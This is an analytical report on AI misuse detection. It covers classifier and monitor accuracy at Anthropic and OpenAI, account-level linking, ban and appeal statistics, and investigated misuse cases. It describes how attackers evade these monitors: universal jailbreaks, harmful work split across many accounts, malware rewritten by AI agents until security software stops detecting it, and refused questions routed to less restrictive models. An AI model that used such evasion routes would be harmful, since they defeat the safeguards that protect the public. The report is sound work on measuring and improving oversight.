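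In December 2025 Anthropic ran the system on real traffic in a shadow deployment, a trial in which a detector records what it would block but does not affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, which makes the improvement look larger than it probably was. The older figure is a share of conversations, which can contain many queries, and comes from a different sample. In their own comparison, the older type of system flagged 0.073% of queries, so the new one flagged about a third fewer. Two intermediate versions flagged even fewer, just under 0.04%. The clearer improvement is that the new system needs only 3.5% of the computing that the older one did.

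The 0.05% also doesn't measure how much misuse the system catches. To test this, red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. Only one attack worked on more than five of the questions. Against the older system, 13 attacks had succeeded in 695,000 attempts, a rate that would produce about four successes in 198,000. The new system is probably harder to break, but at the old rate, one success or none would still happen by luck roughly one time in nine.

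### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a monitor for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that also has two stages. A fast classifier first checks only whether a conversation touches one of these subjects. If it does, a slower "safety reasoner" compares the content with a list of threats and blocks high-risk answers. In the larger models, a detector that uses the model's activations can also pause an answer midway while another check runs.

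OpenAI tested the monitor on deliberately hard cases. Some were borderline conversations from real use, some came from its investigators, and some were invented to cover behaviour OpenAI had not yet seen. The monitor's recall was 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. OpenAI gave no false-positive rate alongside these figures, and we can't judge the monitor by recall alone, because a monitor that blocked every question about biology would have a recall of 100% on that subject.

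OpenAI also reports recall separately for users' prompts (87.7% in biology) and the model's answers (89.7%). The two checks seem to miss many of the same cases, assuming the overall figure counts a case as caught when either check flags it. If their mistakes were unrelated, together they would miss about 1.3% of cases in biology and about 5% in cybersecurity, but the monitor missed 5.2% and 19.4%.

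OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives results for a published safety reasoner that resembles the second stage. Its F1 scores were between 79% and 83% on two public collections of text for content moderation. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful texts that are flagged. A detector with 80% on both has an F1 of 80%. Precision would be much lower on ordinary traffic, where harmful text is rarer.

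Outside researchers have had little chance to check such figures. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) compared specialised misuse detectors on single prompts. It could not include the in-house monitors of companies such as Anthropic, and it found no public, general evaluation of them. Since then, OpenAI has let SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, test its models with safeguards switched on.

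SecureBio's test contains harmful requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that it should answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, refused 66.2% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the harmful requests and 4.7% of the harmless ones. These results measure the whole system rather than the monitor alone, because an evasive answer from the model counts as a refusal even if the monitor did nothing.

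The 66.2% is far below the 94.8% that OpenAI reported for the same model's biology monitor. SecureBio may want models to refuse things that OpenAI's rules allow, and it noted that the answers the model gave varied in risk. But the gap shows how much a detection rate depends on who chooses the test cases.

Astra refused more harmful requests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but also almost five times as many harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol was about 66 times as likely to refuse a harmful request as a harmless one, while Astra was about 18 times as likely. Astra is therefore better at withholding dangerous answers, but its refusals are weaker evidence against the person who asked, which matters if a company bans users for repeated refusals.

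### Flagging for later review

Anthropic also has a detector that runs after Claude has answered. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes following each response with a short instruction that asks Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the user may have asked for something harmful, what kind of harm it was and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation and a priority score for human review.

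At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure agreement with another model, not recall of all real misuse. If the stronger classifier finds 80% of real misuse, and self-assessment finds 78% of those cases and no others, then self-assessment's true recall is only 62%. It probably does find others, because Zhang and colleagues report that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. Some of its "false positives" may therefore be correct.

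AI agents are harder to monitor because they carry out long tasks, and a second model would have to read every step. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Reflection AI trained a small classifier to read an agent's activations instead. It detected 93.1% of harmful chunks of agents' work, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that read the text. The researchers set both to flag at most 5% of the records of harmless work.

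The 93.1% recall is measured per chunk, and the 5% false-positive rate per trace. A harmful task with several harmful chunks gives the detector several chances to catch it, so recall for whole tasks could be higher. A 5% false-positive rate would be a serious problem if each flag stopped the agent, because up to one harmless task in 20 would fail.

The table puts these results together with what OpenAI has published on whole accounts. "Not disclosed" means that the source gives no such figure.

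| Detector | Unit judged | Test set | Recall | False positives or refusals | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weapons classifier (Cunningham and colleagues) | Question and answer together | Red-team attacks; a month of ordinary traffic | Not disclosed; one serious success in 198,000 attacks | 0.05% of ordinary queries | Blocks at once |
| Claude's self-assessment (Zhang and colleagues) | Conversation | Conversations labelled by a stronger classifier | 78%; 94% of high-priority cases | 1% | Flags for review |
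| GPT-5.6 biology monitor (OpenAI) | Prompt and answer | Hard real and invented cases | 94.8% | Not disclosed | Blocks at once |
| GPT-5.6 cybersecurity monitor (OpenAI) | Prompt and answer | Hard real and invented cases | 80.6% | Not disclosed | Blocks at once |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards, tested by SecureBio (OpenAI) | Request | SecureBio's harmful and harmless requests | 66.2% | 1% of harmless requests | Refuses or blocks |
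| GPT-6 Astra with safeguards, tested by SecureBio (OpenAI) | Request | SecureBio's harmful and harmless requests | 82.9% | 4.7% of harmless requests | Refuses or blocks |
| Activation classifier for agents (Alfano and colleagues) | Chunk for recall, trace for false positives | Agents' work from automated red-teaming and vendors | 93.1% | At most 5% of harmless traces | Flags in real time |
| GPT-5.6 account review (OpenAI) | Account | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Review, then possible limits or a ban |

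### How many people it would take

If a chatbot received 100 million queries a day, a classifier with the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's weapons classifier would flag 50,000 of them. Anthropic's classifier blocks answers automatically, so nobody has to review the flags. If a person spent five minutes checking each one, the company would need about 730 reviewers working eight-hour days, five days a week. If one query in 100,000 were a real attempt to get help with a weapon, and the classifier caught every attempt, only 2% of the flags would be correct.

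The first stage flags 5.5% of queries. Checking all of them by hand would take about 57,000 reviewers a day, so the second stage has to be automated.

Banks have worked at a similar scale. The 19 large banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey together reviewed about 44,000 alerts a day. A bank analyst may need to trace payments through several accounts, while someone checking for AI misuse can read a short chat in a minute or two. But five minutes would be far too little to review several hours of an AI agent's work.

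Self-assessment's 1% false-positive rate would produce about 200,000 false flags from 20 million conversations, so people reviewing flagged conversations after the fact would depend heavily on its priority scores to choose what to read first. If those scores are too low for some type of misuse, reviewers will rarely see it, even though the detector flagged it.

### How account-level detection works

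To judge a user by many requests, a company must work out which ones come from the same person. It can compare payment cards, phone numbers, devices and network addresses. This would help with someone like the Tumbler Ridge shooter, who had two ChatGPT accounts.

A determined user can keep switching accounts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* points out that the switching may look unusual, and suggests stronger identity or payment checks to make disposable accounts harder to get. Conversely, thousands of strangers may share one account when a business builds an app on an AI model. OpenAI lets such businesses attach an identifier to each user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off everyone else.

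The company then needs a summary of each user's history, since rereading a year of conversations after every message would cost too much. It could save a brief record of each conversation, much like the one Claude's self-assessment produces, and have a model read the records together. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests monitoring each session for repeated near-copies of a request the model has already refused, and for sudden changes in what the user seems to want, such as a shift from general questions to getting at sensitive data.

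Summaries can also mislead by omitting context. A summary might accurately say that a user asked about poisons in six conversations in a month, but leave out that the user was 300 pages into writing a detective novel. Whoever reads the summary needs quick access to the original conversations, so the company has to keep them.

Clustering finds similar behaviour across accounts. Software turns each request into a list of numbers, so that requests with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then groups the requests whose numbers are close. If 20 new accounts all ask for slightly different versions of the same fake invoice, their requests will form a tight group even if no single request stands out. Requests from 20 students with the same chemistry homework will also form a tight group, so an analyst has to determine which groups are misuse.

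Clustering helps less when the accounts do different things. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) considers a service with tens of thousands of users, one of whom spreads a hacking task over many accounts. As with structuring in banking, the user divides harmful work into pieces that look harmless individually. A standard monitor reads only the current conversation, so it may correctly score every piece as harmless.

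### What researchers have measured for linked activity

Monitors can catch much more misuse when they read the pieces of a task together. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested monitors based on six open models on harmful work divided into parts. With Google's Gemma 4, recall was 81% for a baseline monitor and 97.5% for a "sequential" version. Recall rose with all six models, by 13 to 27 percentage points.

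The same change made the Gemma monitor worse at detecting injection, the benchmark's other type of attack. The sequential monitor could barely tell harmful cases from harmless ones, although the baseline had done well. Another variant, called "sequential action", did well on both types of attack with the larger models, but with the smallest model it caught fewer than half of the injection attacks. A company that tests monitors only on divided work might therefore choose one that makes its detection of other attacks worse.

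This kind of benchmark presents the parts of a task already grouped together. In a real service, the company first has to find them among millions of unrelated requests, and it may miss some or include requests from an innocent person. Results on the benchmark are therefore an upper limit on how well the company could do when it also has to link the requests itself.

A real case suggests that linking accounts is sometimes possible. In 2025 Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used its coding tool against roughly 30 organisations, splitting the work into requests that each looked plausible on their own. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* cites this as evidence that companies can act on linked accounts, but notes that Anthropic did not explain how the attackers had spread their activity across identities. The case also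 doesn't show how many similar campaigns went undetected.

The share of misusers a company finds and the share of innocent users it wrongly suspects matter most for account-level monitoring. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra describe reviews of whole accounts but give neither figure. A rate per request can't replace them. If someone sends 1,000 harmless queries and each has a 0.05% chance of a flag, the chance of at least one flag is 39%, assuming the flags are independent. In reality they aren't independent, and most people will never get a flag while a few will get dozens.

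A wrong suspicion could also reinforce itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's model now refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher-risk. OpenAI also gives its monitors more context to read for those accounts. Banks similarly ask more questions of customers they rate as higher-risk. A security researcher whom OpenAI wrongly rates as high-risk will get more refusals and may rephrase the refused requests. If the monitoring treats repeated attempts as suspicious, the researcher's risk rating could rise further.

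### Experts with legitimate work

An average over all traffic can hide severe problems for a small group. Suppose one query in 1,000 comes from a professional biologist, and the 0.05% of queries that are flagged all come from biologists. The classifier would then flag half of the biologists' queries. The real distribution is unlikely to be this extreme, but Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers they compared it with did.

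Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with very cautious safeguards. They blocked almost all biology queries, because Anthropic judged that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. When a classifier fires, a less capable model answers instead. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the share of ordinary queries that set off the model's biology, cybersecurity and AI-research safeguards at "something like 5%". This rough figure is about 100 times the rate of the weapons classifier on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

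*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 93% to 56% when independent testers triggered its safeguards. The test contains exam questions, not attempts at misuse.

In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules. Its announcement, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), reports that this cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. The announcement doesn't give the number of switches before or after, so we can't tell what share of biology questions the classifier still affects.

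Anthropic also uses "false positive" more narrowly than this report does. It counts a false positive only when the classifier flags something outside the area it is meant to block. That area includes virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, even for people doing legitimate research. If a vaccine researcher asks about growing a virus and gets the weaker model, the classifier has worked as intended, although the researcher is innocent. The classifier could therefore have a low false-positive rate by Anthropic's definition and still block the legitimate work of an entire profession.

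Anthropic gives a sensible reason for accepting this. Some good research looks dangerous, and its example is captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. The classifier can't identify the purpose of such work, and letting a dangerous request through could be catastrophic. A mistaken flag also does the researcher fairly little harm, because a weaker model still answers. The same error rate would be much harder to defend if each flag counted towards a ban.

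One way to avoid this problem is to verify professionals. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, still has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in both fields to apply for a version with looser ones. OpenAI has similar programs. A test of the public version will therefore not show how often the safeguards flag verified experts, so that rate must be measured separately.

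### Attackers and users who change

A test that reuses the same attacks becomes easier to pass as developers fix the weaknesses it exposed. In one of OpenAI's tests, an attack on GPT-5.6 Sol first had a 10% success rate on hacking tasks, which fell to zero after further work. The drop shows that OpenAI fixed that weakness, but not how many others remain.

The UK AI Security Institute tested the same model's safeguards over several rounds. In every round, often within hours, it found new universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, which are ways around the safeguards that work for many different requests. The testers had help that a real attacker lacks, including the monitor's reasoning and instant feedback on what it flagged, but they expected further testing to find more jailbreaks. The 80.6% recall in the table is better read as the result for known kinds of misuse than as a prediction of recall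 against attackers who adapt.

Ordinary use changes too. Anthropic's 0.05% rate comes from a single month that included the Christmas holidays, when fewer laboratories and universities were at work, so the rate might be higher during term time. People also use new models for new tasks. An agent that tests software for hours, for example, produces material that may be unlike anything in the training data of a classifier trained on short chats. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may interrupt long-running tasks and work that does not appear directly related to cybersecurity.

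Developers also change the threshold for blocking requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says that Anthropic left a wider safety margin because the model is better at hacking, and knowingly blocked some harmless requests as a result. Anthropic expected fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than the less capable Opus 5 has. A published rate can be out of date within weeks, so it needs a date and the model's name, and someone has to measure it again after each change.

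### Answers that come from other models

Many tests rely on AI models to decide what counts as misuse, because people can't label millions of conversations. In the self-assessment study, another classifier supplied the labels treated as correct. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on scores from an earlier classifier and used language models to grade whether the red-teamers' answers were harmful. When OpenAI tested the filters on its image generator, it counted an image as violating its rules if that was a grading model's consensus over ten judgments.

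Asking the grader ten times removes some of the random error, but not a mistake that it makes every time. If it always labels a medical photograph as violence, all ten judgments will be wrong, and a detector that makes the same mistake will score well, as bank software does when it copies analysts' errors. The grader and the detector may come from the same family of models, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

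A company can check its labels by having experts judge a random sample without seeing the model's verdict. The sample should include cases that no detector flagged, as it should at a bank. Because misuse is rare, the company would also need to oversample subjects such as biology and hacking, then correct for that in its results. The experts will still disagree about some cases, as specialists did when they sorted cybersecurity requests, so no detector can match all of their judgments.

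## What AI companies' enforcement records show

When an AI company bans someone by mistake, that person finds out and can appeal. A bank's customers usually never learn that the bank has filed a suspicious activity report (SAR) about them, so they can't contest it. Appeals therefore give AI companies evidence about their errors that banks lack. Anthropic publishes worldwide counts of bans and appeals every six months, while OpenAI's transparency page includes neither.

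### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months. The table shows the company's rounded counts since mid-2024 and percentages calculated from them.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals per appeal | Reversals per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
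| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Appeals against Anthropic's bans grew about as fast as the bans in early 2026, but reversals grew 25-fold. If appeals had succeeded at the same rate as in late 2025, Anthropic would have reversed about 13,000 bans instead of 42,000. The counts could mean that a new automatic check caught many people by mistake or that reviewers became more lenient.

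Anthropic gave no reason for the rise in bans, but growth is probably part of it. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) described a spike in usage that briefly took Claude to the top of Apple's US app rankings. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about eightfold between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, based on figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). But revenue also rises when existing customers use Claude more, so it is a poor measure of the number of accounts.

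Fake accounts may explain more of the bans. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. They bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, the reseller replaced it, so one persistent customer could add thousands of bans to the total. But the distillation campaigns for which Anthropic gave account numbers in 2026 used only about 36,000 accounts in total, equal to 0.3% of the bans in the first half of the year.

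Anthropic also seems to have widened its grounds for banning accounts. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described bans as a response to violations of its usage policy, which sets out what people may do with Claude. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) had added violations of its terms of service and its supported regions policy. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) had announced tighter restrictions on companies from countries such as China. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026) shows that in April 2026 Anthropic was introducing identity checks "for a few use cases". Anthropic can require a check when it suspects that someone is reselling access or connecting from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail.

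The 11.4 million therefore includes people banned only because of where they lived. Anthropic's policy justifies banning a student who uses Claude for homework from an unsupported country, but the homework itself isn't misuse. Without a breakdown by reason, we can't tell how many of the bans were related to crime or violence.

### What appeals reveal about mistakes

The table does not show what share of bans were mistaken. In early 2026, reversals were 0.37% of bans and 10.6% of appeals. If every banned user had appealed and succeeded at that 10.6% rate, Anthropic would have reversed about 1.2 million bans.

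The 0.37% is a minimum for the share of bans that were mistaken, as long as each reversal corrected a real error. It counts as correct every ban that nobody appealed. To estimate the true number of mistakes, we need to know how often wrongly banned users appeal and win:

wrongful bans = reversed bans ÷ share of wrongly banned users who appeal and win

Nobody outside Anthropic knows that share, and Anthropic may not know it either. The table shows how much it matters.

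| Wrongly banned users who appeal and win | Implied wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42,000 | 0.37% |
| 20% | 210,000 | 1.8% |
| 5% | 840,000 | 7.4% |
| 3.5% | 1.2 million | 10.6% |

The estimate of 1.2 million assumes that innocent users appeal at the same 3.5% rate as banned users overall. This is probably too pessimistic, because someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal a ban on one of them, while a programmer who has lost access to a paid account has a strong reason to. But many innocent users will still give up, and some will switch to another chatbot. A user has to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, and Anthropic's help page has warned of longer than normal waits for a reply.

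Delays in deciding appeals also distort the 10.6% success rate. Anthropic counts appeals filed and bans overturned in the same six months, so an appeal filed in late June may count in one half-year and its result in the next. If a quarter of the 398,000 appeals were still undecided, the success rate among decided appeals would be 14%.

The false-positive rate is the share of all innocent users whom Anthropic banned, so neither percentage measures it. To calculate it, we would also need to know how many innocent users Anthropic has. If Anthropic wrongly banned 210,000 accounts and left 100 million innocent ones alone, its false-positive rate would be about 0.2%. Of its bans, 1.8% would be mistaken, so its precision, measured as the share of bans that followed the rules, would be about 98%. Its precision in finding serious misuse could still be very low if most of the correct bans were for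 using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't allow it.

### The European reports

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish reports on content moderation, and part of the standard form concerns accuracy. In OpenAI's report for 2024, the section headed "Indicators of accuracy and possible rate of error" contains no error rate. OpenAI wrote there that trained staff usually review the individual violations that can lead to a ban. It also cited a 42% improvement in its moderation model on an internal test. That figure isn't very informative without the starting score, and the test measured how well the model classified text and images, not the accuracy of decisions to close accounts.

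OpenAI disclosed that software records each account's violations, sends warnings, and can close the account after repeated misuse. Staff review any appeal. So a person may have judged each violation while software decided that together they justified a ban. An error rate for the reviewers would miss mistakes in the ban decision, such as a threshold that penalizes heavy use.

The counts for 2025 are also easy to misread. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company records warnings under "suspension" of the service, so the number of suspensions does not show how many people were suspended. If OpenAI removes an item and closes the account that posted it, it counts two actions.

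Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and includes only the features of Claude that fall under the act. Its counts can't be combined with the worldwide figures to work out a European ban rate.

ChatGPT's search function is the one service with a usable denominator. It has about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU by OpenAI's own count, Search Engine Journal reported. But OpenAI's moderation figures also cover ordinary chats, a developer forum and a video generator, so dividing them by that count would mix different groups of users. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) explains that the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act's strictest rules in August 2026 and that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, which may lead to better figures.

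### Child-safety reports

The companies' reports of child sexual abuse material to NCMEC have also risen steeply. OpenAI filed 947 in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 a year later, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025). In the first half of 2026 it filed 126,597. Anthropic (2025) reported 421 pieces of content in late 2024, and its count reached 5,005 in late 2025. It then began counting reports instead, so the 15,079 it gave for early 2026 isn't directly comparable.

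These numbers don't measure how many offenders the companies found. OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or the same image, and it counts supplementary reports. Better detection also raises the count. Until mid-2025 Anthropic described only hash matching of known images, but it later added classifiers that look for new ones.

In the first half of 2026, hash matching produced 84% of Anthropic's reports. Classifiers that recognise previously unknown images produced another 2,018, or 13%. Only 193 concerned other exploitation, such as grooming, trafficking or an imminent risk to a child. Anthropic doesn't explain why these three categories add up to 254 fewer reports than the total. Because most of the reports came from matching files, they provide little evidence of how well the company interprets conversations.

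OpenAI's total is harder to interpret because it combines uploads of abuse material with requests for it. A written request can be ambiguous, since it may come from a novelist or from a survivor describing what happened. According to OpenAI's report for 2024, when a classifier flags an image, the company temporarily removes it and a moderator decides whether it is illegal before the company reports it. Google also publishes its number of NCMEC reports but doesn't say what share involves AI, so its figures can't be used for comparison.

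NCMEC received 21.3 million reports from all sources in 2025 and passed more than 53,000 of them, or 0.25%, to police as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. The others may still be useful, just as a SAR may help a detective years later.

A wider legal duty can sharply increase the number of reports. Online platforms sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, after the US REPORT Act extended their duty to report. NCMEC's *The work never stops* calls the new total a "more realistic reflection" of the number of trafficked children. That may be true, because platforms were previously free not to report what they saw. By Takáts's reasoning, though, we would also need to know how many of the extra reports were accurate, and the count doesn't show that.

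### Misuse the companies have found

Besides counts of bans and reports, the companies publish detailed accounts of some of their investigations. OpenAI began doing so in February 2024 and had described more than 40 networks by October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The networks' activities included scams, hacking, covert propaganda and attempts by authoritarian governments to control their populations.

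The fullest recent collection of cases is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. One suspected Russian espionage group used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until it was no longer detected. In another case, a company ran over 20 dating apps on which most of the supposed singles were chatbots. In two weeks, chatbots posing as more than 4,700 different people talked to at least 25,000 users.

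The dating case shows why a classifier that reads one conversation at a time can miss serious fraud. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed that the company was deceiving its customers for money, so Anthropic had to look at the business behind the conversations.

Investigators often rely on evidence that a classifier would never receive. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four sources of leads: detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information. It doesn't give the number of cases from each. The table shows some of the clues the two companies have described.

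| Case | Clues | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Research on making a virus more transmissible (Anthropic) | A classifier blocked a grant application; the institute was military | Number not given; a platform serving dozens of researchers |
| Distillation by three Chinese AI companies (Anthropic) | Repetitive prompts, shared payment methods, coordinated timing, tips from partners | About 24,000 |
| Phishing by suspected Chinese hackers (OpenAI) | Overlap with security firms' reports; an email address also reportedly used for phishing | A "cluster" |
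| Malware by Russian-speaking criminals (OpenAI) | Posts in a Telegram channel | Number not given |

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes the phishing case, and a companion OpenAI page covers the Russian-speaking group. In a third case, OpenAI connected Korean-language accounts to hacking that the security company Trellix had already described. Some users also revealed their own misuse. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a propaganda team that asked ChatGPT to polish its internal work reports, which explained how the team tried to avoid detection.

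The number of accounts involved in misuse is a poor guide to the harm. Moonshot, one of the companies accused of distillation, used 5,380 fraudulent accounts through a reseller. A single subscriber in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards, as The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports.

Counting suspicious acts within an account doesn't help much either. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) gave risk scores to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. The number of hacking techniques an account used was only weakly related to its score. The attackers in Anthropic's 2025 espionage case received the maximum score but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. They stood out because they had an AI agent carry out one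 stage of an attack after another. A monitor that only adds up each account's flags would have ranked them too low.

Guru and colleagues also found that the share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second. They take this as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. These explanations are hard to separate because the researchers chose accounts they had enough detail to classify.

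These cases are all selected successes. Anthropic writes that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones, and the 832 hacking accounts are a subset of those it investigated. The cases show that the companies sometimes find serious misuse, including misuse spread over many accounts. We can't use them to estimate recall, the share of all misuse that the companies catch, because we don't know how many groups Anthropic missed for each one it caught.

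Anthropic's finances show that some misuse continued for a while before the company acted. When it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules had brought in 5% to 7% of its $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The estimate could change as Anthropic discovers activity it had missed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), and some banned customers may return through new accounts. The estimate covers breaches of commercial terms as well as harmful use, so it doesn't measure crime. But it shows that stricter monitoring costs the company money, which partly offsets the incentive to ban too many people.

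### Mistaken suspicion of security developers

The 42,000 reversals in early 2026 are the best evidence that Anthropic bans people by mistake, although some may have been second chances for users who did break a rule. Anthropic doesn't say what the reinstated users had been doing, so there is little public evidence on how many were security developers. Still, there are good reasons to expect mistaken bans in this group.

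Attackers and defenders need much of the same code. In the study by Guru and colleagues, 67% of the banned accounts had used Claude to develop malware and 65% to disguise files or code. A company's own testers may do both to check its defences. The study can't show how often Anthropic confuses attackers with defenders, because it includes only accounts that Anthropic had already judged malicious.

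Anthropic now handles risky requests that could come from either attackers or defenders through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets approved defenders continue their work. This should reduce mistaken bans among those who apply. But an independent developer who writes security tools at weekends may not know about the program until Claude refuses a request or Anthropic closes their account.

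Even genuine security work doesn't prove that someone is harmless. One attacker in Anthropic's September report claimed to have earned $2,000 and $5,000 bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report security flaws. The companies that paid those bounties were also among the attacker's extortion victims. A reviewer who saw only the bounties would have had good reason to dismiss a flag.

Stolen credentials can make misuse appear to come from a victim. In the same group of cases, hackers stole a company's API key, a code that lets its software use an AI model, and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. The AI provider's monitoring would have correctly detected misuse but attributed it to the company that owned the key. Closing the account might stop the attack, but it would also cut off the victim, and reporting the account holder to the police could do the victim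 much more harm.

An honest complaint about overcautious safeguards can also look just like an excuse. The developer of the platform behind the virus research asked Claude to help write software that sent sensitive biology questions to less restrictive models, and described this as a fix for models that refused too much. Many legitimate biologists have the same complaint, so reviewers can't treat it as a sign of guilt or innocence.

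### Sharing information between companies

Like a bank, each AI company sees only part of what a customer does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that some groups use different models at different stages of their work. The dating apps used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and short replies. The platform for virus researchers sent a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse, and the competitor would see them as first attempts.

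The companies already share some of what they find. Anthropic says it gives technical indicators, such as network addresses, to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Partners who had seen the same groups on their own services also helped Anthropic in the distillation cases. In the dating case, Anthropic told the other AI companies how the operators had used their models, and told Apple and Google how the apps had evaded review. OpenAI shared indicators from a Cambodian job scam with industry partners and authorities.

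Sharing information could help AI companies catch a much larger share of misuse, if it works as well as it did in the BIS's simulated bank data. It can also spread mistakes. Suppose Anthropic tells OpenAI that a network address belongs to a criminal group. Unrelated people may use the same address, just as more than a dozen unrelated customers used a single reseller's account in one of Anthropic's biology cases. If OpenAI treated everyone at the address as a suspect, it could close innocent people's accounts. A user who then won an appeal at Anthropic would still be banned from ChatGPT, and might never learn why.

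A shared address is therefore better used to choose accounts for review than as proof of guilt. Leads like this can include many people doing harmless work. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, and only some had notable potential for harm. Banning everyone because of their institution would have mostly affected people doing harmless research, though many of them may still have broken the regional rules.

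The published cases describe what companies shared, but not how many accounts the recipients closed as a result or how many of those closures they later reversed. Companies could record the source of each lead and compare reversal rates across sources. If bans based on one partner's tips were reversed far more often than bans based on a company's own detection, the company would know to check that partner's tips more carefully.

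### Figures that would reveal precision

An outsider could learn more about wrongful bans from a small random sample of bans than from the full count of appeals. Suppose independent reviewers examined 1,000 randomly chosen bans out of the 11.4 million and found 50 mistakes. The estimated error rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.7% to 6.4%, or roughly 420,000 to 720,000 wrongful bans. The estimate would include people who never appealed.

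A simple random sample would consist mostly of Anthropic's most common types of bans, perhaps those for fake accounts and use from unsupported regions. It might contain only one or two bans for violent threats. The reviewers should take a separate sample for each main reason, and the company should publish the number of bans for each. The reviewers would have to see the original conversations, with names removed, because a summary could repeat the mistake that led to the ban. They should also record the cases they couldn't agree on.

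Appeal data would be more informative if companies tracked each group of bans until all appeals were decided, and said whether each reversal corrected an error or gave the user another chance. Companies would also have to publish the number of active accounts for outside readers to estimate the false-positive rate. None of these figures would show how much misuse companies missed.

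## Cases of missed warnings and reports to police

Unlike totals of bans and reports, court records and company letters sometimes show what went wrong when a firm missed a serious case. Monitoring can fail at five steps: coverage (whether the firm examines the activity at all), detection (whether its software or staff notice something wrong), review (how a person interprets the warning), decision (whether the firm acts on it), and response (what the firm or the police then do).

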